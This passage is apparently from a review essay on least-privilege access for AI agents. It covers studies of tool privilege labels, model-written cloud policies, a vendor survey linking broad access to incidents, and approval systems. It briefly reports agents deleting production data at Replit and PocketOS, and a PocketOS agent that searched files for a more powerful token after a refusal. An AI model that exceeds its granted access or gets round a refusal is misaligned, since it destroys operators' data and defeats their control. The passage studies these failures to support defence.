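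Telling agents how much privilege each tool carries reduces over-privileged choices but is not enough to prevent them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced excessive choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly made the agent try the ordinary tools before turning to the powerful one. With both the labels and an instruction to use the least privilege, the best result was 51.1% of scenarios completed without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

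Training may work better than labels. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model completed tasks safely 34 percentage points more often than the untrained version given the same rules. The trained model still needed explicit instructions on unfamiliar kinds of interface.

Writing a policy for someone else to enforce is a different skill. In an early test reported in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, lists of requests to allow or deny and asked it to write AWS policies. It produced valid policies that handled 83.82% of the requests correctly on average. At that rate, it would misjudge about 6 of the 36 permissions in the shop's account.

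When given plain descriptions instead, GPT-4 usually wrote a policy that allowed some requests the correct policy refused and refused some that it allowed. GPT-4 did much better when an engineer wrote the description in a strict format, but to do that, the engineer must already have decided most of what the policy should contain.

Newer models still grant agents too little access in some places and too much in others. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 120 tasks in which a model must identify the files an agent needs to read, change or run. According to *Trust Is Not a Score*, research on this problem shows that leading models omit permissions the task needs while granting others that are unused or sensitive. Telling such a model to be stricter might therefore remove a needed permission and leave a dangerous one in place.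 In *Sapien*, one policy blocked a legitimate booking because the hotel was listed as "London Luxury Hotel" in the prompt and "London Luxury" in the database. Other policies specified a folder when they should have specified a single file, which left the rest of the folder open to an attacker.

Automated checks may miss errors of the second kind. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined model-assisted repairs to Terraform files. In nine cases, the repair passed every automated check but left a wildcard in the policy, so the grant covered every resource. The study recommends testing what a policy actually permits, which AWS's Access Analyzer can help with.

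People also write flawed policies. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined developers' policies for serverless applications, which are small programs that a cloud runs on demand. It found wildcard permissions in 184 applications (23.3%), and only 52 (6.6%) followed the usual advice to give each function its own policy. A model's draft could therefore improve on what many teams have now, provided somebody tests that it allows the actions the application needs and blocks the rest.

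### The survey linking broad access to incidents

Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access products, published the most striking figure in favour of least privilege. In its survey, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access each task needed. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders for Teleport in December 2025, at organisations with 500 or more employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that the leaders were in the United States and that the survey counted chat tools and compliance automation, as well as agents, as AI in infrastructure.

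The overall incident rate of 59% in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog (Pitts, 2026), includes both the 35% who had confirmed an AI-related incident and the 24% who only suspected one. The post gives the access question as "Do AI systems often have more access than humans?" Of those who answered, 51% said "Yes, slightly" and 19% said "Yes, significantly".

Teleport's announcement doesn't give the sizes of the two groups it compares, but they can be estimated from the percentages. If every organisation belonged to one group or the other, about 146 were over-privileged and 59 were not, and the 17% represents about 10 organisations. The larger group would be about 71% of the sample, close to the 70% who said AI had more access than people. The "over-privileged" group may therefore consist largely of organisations that answered "slightly".

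The survey can't establish Pitts's conclusion that least privilege can reduce incidents by up to 4.5 times. Companies that use AI more heavily probably give it more access and also have more opportunities for incidents. Companies may also be more likely to check their permissions, and find them too broad, after an incident. The same person reported both the access and the incident, so someone who had just dealt with a failure might have judged the access more harshly.

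In the same survey, organisations confident in their AI deployments reported an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest. Pitts supposes that this is because the confident organisations have deployed more complex systems. Differences in complexity could also explain much of the gap in incident rates between broad and narrow access.

The survey is better evidence of how companies use AI. Of its respondents, 43% said AI changed their infrastructure without human oversight at least once a month, and 7% didn't know how often this happened. Some of these changes may have been harmless, since an automatic change to a test server might need no review. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which could mean that most requests are reasonable or that few people read them.

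Better-designed approval requests might help. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests ConLeash, a system that lets a user approve a range of similar actions and asks again only when the agent goes outside that range. On 984 prepared traces, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through and caught 99.4% of calls that needed a new decision. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). These figures measure whether the system asked at the right moment, not whether people then made good decisions.

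### What incident reports leave out

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS show that an agent with broad access can destroy production data. They can't show how likely this is, because nobody publishes how many agents do similar work without trouble.

Reports also differ on causes, as Amazon's and the Financial Times's did over Kiro. Even people who agree on the events can emphasise different parts of them. Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case where an instruction failed to confine the agent to the test system, while Crane blamed the unrestricted token. A clearer instruction might have prevented the deletion, and a narrower token would have prevented it whatever the instruction said, but the incident alone doesn't show which failure is more common.

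The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on near misses. If a narrow role stops an agent from deleting a database, the only trace may be a refused request in a log, and the company has little reason to publish it. Public reports describe the failures of limits much more often than their successes. Companies could fill part of this gap by counting refused requests and checking which would have done harm, though many would turn out to be legitimate requests refused because the role was set up incorrectly.

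### Which recommendations have direct tests

| Evidence | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Direct tests on agents | Check each call against a policy; give the agent few, narrow tools; simulate repairs and have a person review the risky ones; don't rely on prompts alone |
| Mainly analogy with staff and service accounts | Separate identities; narrow cloud roles; permission ceilings; expiring credentials; separate accounts; protected backups |
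| No published test of the effect on harm, as far as is known | Named sponsors; quarterly access reviews; autonomy after a trial period; rehearsed shutdown |

The first group relies on direct tests, but most of them use simulated tasks, so its evidence isn't necessarily the strongest. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that researchers haven't tested per-call policies in software repositories, where ordinary documentation often contains real commands. This gap matters for coding assistants, which work in repositories every day.

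The analogy behind the second group is strong where the cloud enforces the limit, because the cloud checks every principal in the same way. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that the system never created. The analogy is weaker where the limit depends on how the principal behaves after a refusal. An ordinary backup script stops or retries after an error, but the agent at PocketOS searched other files and found a more powerful token. Narrow roles therefore need less new evidence than the assumption that an agent will use only the role it was given.

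The third group depends most on people. A quarterly review reduces harm only if the reviewer recognises and removes excessive permissions, and a sponsor helps only if they know what the agent does. Companies could easily test both by adding a harmless but unnecessary permission to some agents and counting how many reviewers notice it.
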